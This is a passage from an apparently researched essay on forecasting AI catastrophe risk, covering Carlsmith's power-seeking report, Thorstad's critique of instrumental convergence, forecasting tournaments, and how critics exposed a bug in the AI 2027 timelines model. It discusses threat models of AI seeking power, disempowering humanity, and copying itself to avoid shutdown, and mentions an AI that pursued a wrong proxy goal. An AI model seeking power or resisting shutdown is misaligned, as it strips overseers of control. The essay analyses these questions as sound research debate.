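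A good theory can stand in for past cases when estimating a probability. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because they understand how size relates to frequency. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it, so forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on the forecaster's judgement. We might trust that judgement if the forecaster had a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill at this kind of question. They support this with their calculation about a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%.

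Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation compares two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event and differ only in that one never gives a probability below 1%. A standard scoring rule gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. The forecaster without the 1% floor scores better by only about 0.000025 per forecast on average, because few events are rare enough for the floor to matter. Luck easily hides a difference that small, so it takes about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

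They assume, however, that the two people forecast different events. If both forecast the same ones, their scores differ only on the rare events, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.005. By our calculation, the number of forecasts needed to be 95% sure which is better then falls to

(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

If the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. Overestimation of rare risks is therefore hard but possible to detect, and the essay is wrong to call it "empirically undetectable". Forecasts of extinction still can't be tested this way, because nobody has a thousand similar questions with known answers. Excellence at forecasting elections also doesn't show any skill at predicting alien landings, to use the essay's example.

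Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they think AI will change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Both are plausible sources of bias. Their argument about incentives is weaker. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, so they expect an unsure forecaster to choose the high end of a range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range and is also the correct probability for somebody that unsure.

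### What a probability is for

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, with or without numbers. Phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different people, while probabilities show where they disagree and how new evidence changes their minds. She gave the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade.

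Another of her examples contains a mistake. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers contradict each other, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. The mistake rather supports her case for using numbers, because nobody could have caught it if she had written only "very unlikely" and "a bit more likely".

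The Ukraine forecasts show that a crowd can make useful predictions about an unusual event, but wars between neighbours are far less unusual than human extinction, and this question had an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts, or in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects. They object to a government acting on a probability that nobody can justify. In their view, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify the probability first.

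That is a view about political legitimacy, and better forecasting wouldn't settle it. Someone who thinks governments should take precautions against poorly understood dangers would put the burden of proof on the developers instead. One reader of the essay objected that the uncertainty also counts against its own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast. They also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know which policies raise it.

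A second reader noticed a flaw that forecasters could address, which is that an AI forecast usually includes a guess about how people will respond. A low number might mean that AI is harmless, or that the forecaster expects an enormous effort to make it safe, and these have opposite implications for a government deciding whether to make the effort. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect one, and this shows what deflection would be worth.

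So the missing reference class and the missing theory are real flaws in any claim that these percentages are measurements, but Hickman mostly defends percentages as summaries of opinion, which need neither.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests a way to distinguish the two, using the example of a die with three sides hidden. One of the three visible sides has a star and the other two are blank, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence shows a star on only one of the six sides, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

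Two experts can both give a 25% probability of catastrophe and mean very different things. One might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't be one. The other might have almost no evidence either way, which Lohn's method could express as a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Reporting both numbers would show policymakers the difference, but experts would have to guess two numbers instead of one.

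### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them. The reviewers who then gave their own probabilities included Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and David Thorstad, a philosopher who often criticises arguments about existential risk.

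| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would gain it | 65% | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 0.1% | 40% | 75% |
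| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% | 20% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.5% | 65% |

Carlsmith's overall probability of catastrophe is more than 200,000 times Thorstad's. Timelines explain almost none of the gap, since Thorstad thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would be able to build such AI by 2070. Their disagreement over two premises, the difficulty of building safe systems and the step from damage to permanent disempowerment, accounts for a factor of 32,000. Errors in forecasts of when AI will arrive, such as those critics found in the AI 2027 model, could therefore hardly affect the gap.

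Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because he would have to survive six stages, each with a 50% chance. titotal suggests that Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking how closely the stages were related, since a candidate who had survived four of them was probably strong enough to survive the fifth. People may also hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the final estimate. Kokotajlo had this worry about Carlsmith's method, and his own six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall.

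Carlsmith knew about these problems and tried a version with three premises, 65% × 35% × 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The check is weak because he deliberately made his numbers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. He also reported that the total ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He added that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

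One complaint from the more worried side, that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents, rests on a misreading of his report. The 80% is for his second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build systems with all the properties in the first. The other 20% covers a future in which collections of specialised tools do the job just as well.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises, so it doesn't show which of them he had changed. Becoming certain of the first two would be enough to raise his original 5% total to about 10%.

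### Whether AI would seek power because power is useful

Thorstad's main criticism concerns the third and fourth premises. People usually defend them with "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that although power would help most agents achieve their goals, it doesn't follow that most will pursue it, still less that they will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

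Carlsmith's argument therefore requires an AI whose goals are more than slightly wrong. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerously so. The AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Thorstad accepts that training often produces wrong goals, and cites a simple AI that learned to open chests with keys and then collected keys while ignoring the chests. But he thinks these examples depend on very simple systems, and that AI trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes.

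Thorstad tested this by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands what people want, but it is weak evidence because a system can understand human morality and still act against it. Thorstad himself notes elsewhere in the paper that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to tell us.

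Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Most of their theorems build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. They aim to show that for most possible goals, keeping options open is a way to gain power. Thorstad replies that this work also does not show that AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

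Other critics had made related points. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow observed in 2023 that being a billionaire would help him, but that he was unlikely to try to become one because of the effort and the chance of failure. Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI would compare taking over the world with getting rich through trade and law, and might well prefer getting rich even if it could take over.

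Carlsmith replied that the downsides of a takeover matter as much as the critics say, but that they could change. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If taking over became easy enough, an AI wouldn't need extreme goals to find it worthwhile. He also pointed to a part of his report about controlling an AI's options and incentives, as an employer does by denying a contractor access to the company's bank account. One commenter who had accused him of ignoring the downsides and benefits of a takeover withdrew the charge and apologised.

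Still, he called his discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of the report, and added references to his critics. He no longer saw a very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AI that couldn't take over easily by many different routes. He saw only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

This is a real gap in the argument, and critics who were at least partly outsiders found it. The gap doesn't settle how much the probability should change. Thorstad shows that the leading arguments don't establish the claim, but an unproven claim can still be 40% likely. His criticism gives good reason to doubt Carlsmith's figure for the third premise, but little support for his own 0.1%.

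### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to improve such estimates by having people argue about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On the distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

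Few participants changed their minds, and the groups remained far apart. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, so the experts disagreed among themselves at least as much as with the superforecasters.

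The institute also found that the form of a question can greatly change the answer. When it asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause extinction, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers already in mind. Being asked for a percentage makes people think of numbers between 1 and 100, while the lightning example makes them think of very small odds. The respondents were members of the public, and experts might be less easily swayed, but at least one of the two answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

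By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the biggest surprises concern AI. Here are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
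| Top AI score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' forecasts made the combined result about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did, if the four outcomes are treated as independent. But faster progress in language models caused all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

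Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but experts more so. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Expecting slow change helped with hydrogen but hurt with AI. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

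On the tournament's AI questions, the superforecasters were less accurate than the AI experts. This undercuts one piece of advice from Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that anyone who does use the tournament's risk estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts', because earlier research had found generalists with forecasting training to be more accurate.

The results support their broader argument, however. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurately participants had forecast the next three years and how much risk they saw by 2100. The test was limited, with only 38 questions, most of them not about AI. But it means that neither side can yet point to its record as a reason to trust its estimate of extinction risk.

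A harder test is due in 2030. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave a 9% chance.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

The tournament's participants may have disagreed because they hadn't listened to one another for long enough. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Both groups read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

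Sceptics and concerned forecasters hardly changed their estimates during the project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who did change their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

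The sceptics and the concerned group had similar long-run expectations about the technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

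The two sides were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many of the sceptics considered even their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Evidence from the next few years of AI therefore won't bring the two sides together unless it is much more dramatic than they expect.

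The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the large mammals that died out when humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many logical steps, which the sceptics distrusted. One commenter suggested that this difference comes from the burden of proof, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic only has to point out that it never has. Another thought this was probably right but did not justify relying on such arguments, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records.

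### How the sceptics' forecasts have turned out

The superforecasters have the best-documented record of any sceptical group, and their record on AI is poor. They gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened, and they expected the most expensive training run in 2050 to cost less than one did in 2025.

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers also gave low estimates of risk, partly because they expected slow progress. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that people would be able to build the kind of AI described in Carlsmith's first premise by 2070. That already looks too low, now that AI agents can complete software projects that would take a person a week. Aschenbrenner's figure was 25%, but by June 2024 he was forecasting AGI by about 2027.

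Gary Marcus has done better than that, though not consistently. He was largely right that AI wouldn't be a great help with AI research by the end of 2025, but wrong to predict that AI agents would remain demos for years. His claim that AGI won't arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 is still unresolved.

Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, many of whom expected fast progress. Half thought AI would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best AI reached 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium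 to high, which it did.

Their clearest error in the other direction was expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

The survey's 421 participants have a better record than the superforecasters, but the comparison isn't fair. They forecast one year ahead with recent models available to them, while the tournament's participants forecast three years ahead from 2022 and finished before ChatGPT existed. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. Short-run accuracy didn't separate the two camps in the tournament either.

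Forecasters who are concerned about AI risk have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who came third in that survey, gave only a 20% chance that the best AI's time horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she wrote that she now expected it to exceed 100 hours. The sceptics' errors were larger, but almost everyone who published numerical forecasts of AI capabilities has underestimated them.

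None of this refutes a criticism that others can check for themselves. Yarrow Bouchard, who found the error in the LEAP report, had also given odds of well under one in 1,000 to a "slow" scenario whose programming part has already come true. But the error was in the report's published wording, no matter who pointed it out. The superforecasters' failure to foresee the Olympiad result likewise doesn't supply the reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing, or the step that Thorstad found missing from the argument for power-seeking.

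A critic's record matters when the critic asks for trust instead of offering an argument. Anyone who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate because superforecasters are usually right is relying on their record, and their record on AI is now a reason for doubt. That doesn't make the experts' 3% correct. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of only 8.6%, and predicting how fast AI will improve is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill us.

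## How criticism reaches forecasters

Even a criticism that anyone can check needs somebody to act on it. Peter Johnson and titotal did more than any other critics to correct the AI 2027 timelines model, and both raised their objections in public after hundreds of people had seen drafts. Critics also reach forecasters in several other ways, and the channels differ in what the critic gets to see, whether the forecaster has to answer, and how long a correction takes.

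| Channel | What the critic can see | What the forecaster has to do | A documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code and data | Enough to rerun the forecast | Nothing | titotal's backcast exposed the AI 2027 bug in June 2025, and the forecasters confirmed it about six months later |
| Paid bounty | Whatever is public | Judge each claim and pay for valid ones | The forecasters promised titotal $500 in their first reply, in June 2025 |
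| Drafts sent to readers | Unpublished text, sometimes with code | Nothing | Hundreds of people saw AI 2027, and nobody reported the bug |
| Commissioned review | A full draft, often with access to the author | Consider the review | Roodman objected to averaging the bio anchors in April 2020, but Cotra kept the average |
| Forum comment | Whatever is public | Nothing, though other users may notice silence | The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its LEAP report within 12 days of Bouchard's explanation |
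| Press essay | Whatever is public | Nothing | Marcus complained in mid-2025 that AI 2027 hid its uncertainty, and the website added a note in November |
| Journal peer review | The manuscript, and code if the journal asks for it | Satisfy the editor before publication | AI 2027 did not go through a journal |

How quickly an error is corrected seems to depend more on the error than on how the criticism reaches forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute could confirm its mistake by rereading its own question, whereas the AI 2027 bug was in a formula that produced plausible numbers. The November note can't be credited to Marcus, because by then newspapers were misreporting the forecast and titotal had complained about its presentation.

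### What a bounty buys

On the AI 2027 website, the AI Futures Project offered to pay critics $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, if the change would have made the scenario substantially different. It offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to bet with people who disagreed with its forecasts.

In the end titotal and Johnson received $500 each, five times the advertised payment for finding an error but not much for the work involved. METR paid the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour, and at those rates $500 covers five to ten hours. titotal went through the code, derived its formulas and ran his own simulations, which probably took much longer.

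Titotal doesn't seem to have criticized AI 2027 for the money, either. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes titotal's explanation that he had been content to dismiss the project and wait for its predictions to fail. He changed his mind because it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. He might never have examined a less famous forecast, even one with the same bounty and the same bug.

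The forecasters promised titotal the money before they understood his most important finding, a bug whose correction later moved the model's median by nine months. Their first reply based the award on three other problems: an unrepresentative graph, a weak argument in a footnote and an inconsistency between two parts of the model.

Bets take longer to settle and test a forecast's overall accuracy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. He stands to win $100 or lose $800, so the bet is worth making only if he is at least about 89% sure he will win. It will be settled based on how things stand in April 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues worried that most of the other bets people offered depended mainly on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Losing such a bet would cost the forecasters money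 without showing them which part of their model was wrong.

### The reply in June and the reply in December

Johnson joked that the model would get from "a sloth with an abacus" to AGI within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues responded to him within weeks of publication. They admitted that they had implemented the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but defended the trend itself as a real possibility. Lifland kept discussing the problems with Johnson and revised the model in May 2025, a month after publication.

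titotal's critique took longer to work through. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered it with a forum comment in June. They thanked him and conceded several mistakes, but said that his arguments weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. They also said that they hadn't studied his section on research speedups in depth and probably never would, since it mostly concerned the original version of the model. The bug was in the part of the model that this section discussed.

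Lifland later edited the comment to say that changes prompted by the critique might well move the median significantly after all. The AI Futures Project published its full response about six months after the critique and apologised for the delay. The group now acknowledged "a few outright errors" and gave the size of the shift. It released its new model on 31 December, according to its blog, so the old model's corrected date was current for only a few weeks.

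The June reply was right that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 remained a serious possibility even after the corrections. But Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the whole critique before checking the part that mattered most. To their credit, they said they hadn't checked it, so a reader in June could have treated their conclusion as provisional. Anyone who read only the opening of the reply would probably have thought the matter was settled.

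### Why hundreds of readers missed the bug

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and helped with AI 2027, said its review before publication was the most intense he had seen for any big writing project. Dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, commented on drafts over many revisions.

Almost all of the reviewers were reading the scenario. The team sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but believes hardly anybody looked at it. It did ask a few people to review the timelines forecast specifically, most notably the forecasters at FutureSearch. But their main job was to supply their own estimates for the model's inputs, and the team didn't specifically ask them about its structure. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found. One team member estimated that the timelines model received about 5% as much effort as the scenario.

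Critics who are sent a draft may not read all of it. The AI Futures Project says it sent Gary Marcus the full website, but he reported reading only "a little piece of it in draft".

More readers of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have helped, because finding the bug in the code required somebody to run the simulation backwards or compare the formula with what Lifland had meant. If 300 people receive a draft and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the bug this way, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. If the forecasters instead ask three people to try to break the code, and each has an even chance of succeeding, it is about 88%. The forecasters could also have run the simulation backwards themselves, and they have said that this would have exposed the bug.

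People disagree somewhat about how much the timelines model mattered to the scenario. Habryka thought of it as a rough check on a story whose authors had other reasons for believing it. Kokotajlo called this somewhat accurate but said it undersold the modelling, which had helped to move his median to 2028. He said they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. If many reviewers thought of the model as Habryka did, that would help explain why they skipped it. Many readers outside the field thought the story came out of the model, and one commenter said they were very surprised to hear that it didn't.

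titotal's own article had a similar problem. He gave the forecasters a chance to respond before publishing, and at least one other person commented on a draft. It still came out with the accusation about RE-Bench that he had to retract.

A commissioned reviewer has a clearer job and more reason to read the technical parts. David Roodman's review of Cotra's draft focused on her method of combining the anchors, which a casual reader would probably have accepted. But an author can read such a review carefully and still disagree, as Cotra did. Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities for each of his premises, so readers can see exactly where they disagreed with him, even though his report didn't adopt their numbers. The weakness of commissioned review is that the forecaster or the funder usually picks the reviewers, who may overlook the same errors as the forecaster.

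### The argument for journals

The economist Tyler Cowen linked to titotal's critique under the title "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and said it vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". In a passage quoted in *Where's the foom?*, he had earlier asked for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk from AI was fairly high. People suggested three papers, including Carlsmith's report.

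Mowshowitz called the demand absurd. He thought titotal's critique was itself peer review, so the system had worked, and he called traditional peer review "completely broken".

One reader answered that Mowshowitz had missed the purpose of a journal. An editor independent of the authors chooses anonymous reviewers, and the authors have to address their objections before the paper is published. The reader argued that most people who read AI 2027 will never see titotal's critique, but they will see pages of supplementary research and assume that the authors know what they are doing. People can also still criticise a peer-reviewed paper after publication.

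The reader has the stronger argument, because a review that arrives two months after a million people have read the forecast can't replace one done beforehand. But a journal might not have found the bug, since referees often judge a paper without running its code. A good referee might well have asked why the 10% reduction in doubling times had no range, or how the model performed on past data, and answering the second question would have led to the bug.

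A long review would also have made the model's starting point outdated. It was a time horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had published only weeks before. If horizons doubled every four and a half months, as the forecasters assumed, that figure would have been too low by a factor of about six after a year in review. The forecasters could have updated it before publication, but the reviewers would then have approved a forecast with different inputs from the published one.

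Some journals won't consider this kind of work. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI*, the economist Jakub Growiec reports that editors rejected his paper with Klaus Prettner on AI risk and economic growth seven times without sending it to referees. One rejection came from *Futures*, a journal devoted to studying the future, whose editor said the topic was outside its scope.

When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, the referees complained that its probabilities of catastrophe were subjective and lacked empirical support. They also found its definition of AI alignment too abstract, and its assumption that an AI takeover would be irreversible too absolute. Growiec replied that nobody can measure the frequency of human extinction by AI, and that the main argument didn't rely on any particular probability. The paper found that even a very small chance of extinction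 would in most circumstances justify spending more on reducing it.

This account comes from the rejected author himself, and another researcher responded that he had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many failures. Growiec still considers peer review the best tool available and wants journals to publish far more of this research. But Cowen's advice is hard to follow if editors won't consider the work. The complaint about subjective probabilities also wouldn't have improved the paper much, since the whole subject has that limitation and the authors couldn't fix it.

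### The argument over the word "bad"

titotal called his article "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". Mowshowitz praised its substance and thanked him for it, but objected to the word "bad" and to similar jabs in the text. He thought such language served to lower the status of AI 2027 and did nothing to help anyone understand its flaws. He also listed the titles of titotal's other blog posts, many of them sceptical about AI, and hinted that the author might have an axe to grind.

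Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the title of titotal's critique. He said titotal had already discussed the objections with the forecasters in private and was now telling a wider audience that the model didn't deserve its prestige. Nanda argued that the title had to make that point quickly because many people read nothing else.

A commenter on LessWrong thought Mowshowitz was holding the critic to a stricter standard than the forecasters. The commenter argued that AI 2027 had also tried to change what people took seriously, with a gripping story and a media campaign, and that these techniques can promote a false claim as well as a true one. Habryka, who acknowledged his own bias, answered that AI 2027 had done nothing as crude as calling an opponent's work bad in a title. He also pointed to its long private review as evidence of good faith. The commenter then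 looked through earlier posts and accepted that writers in this community mostly avoid such titles, but worried that the custom discourages criticism from outsiders, who may not know about it.

That worry is reasonable. The word "bad" in titotal's title was uninformative, and naming the error there would have been more useful to people who read no further. But he supported the judgement with code and calculations that others could check, and the bug was real regardless of the article's title or his other blog posts.

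The framing affected the discussion. The AI Futures Project devoted a section of its full response to whether the model was "bad". Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that he had accepted some of titotal's specific criticisms but still found the article too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He also credited Johnson with finding problems earlier, and noted that Johnson hadn't written "a big post" about them. titotal's article is much better known than Johnson's objections, probably partly because of its provocative title. It drew a response from Cowen and a long analysis from Mowshowitz.

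### How far a correction travels

When titotal's critique appeared, the forecasters had already posted the model they revised in May, but they hadn't announced it, so most readers had no reason to look for it. Lifland apologised for not announcing it and said he was glad titotal had noticed the new version.

Attentive readers can also get a forecast's history wrong. Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since AI 2027 was published. Kokotajlo corrected him in the comments, saying he had moved it before publication. The timing matters because Mowshowitz's version would mean that events had proved the scenario too fast within three months.

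METR's Thomas Kwa has remarked that the caveats get stripped out. METR can explain on its website how to interpret a two-hour task, but a person who shares the graph on social media can leave out the explanation. A correction can be left out in the same way if the forecaster publishes it separately from the claim. The AI Futures Project published a post subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings" on 27 January 2026, after newspapers had confused its modes and medians. The post was likely to reach people who follow the group's blog, who were the least likely to need it.

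Correcting the original page works better because later readers see the new text. But the AI 2027 website's note about the mode and the medians went up more than seven months after publication. Earlier readers would have had to return to the site or follow the group's later work to learn what had changed.
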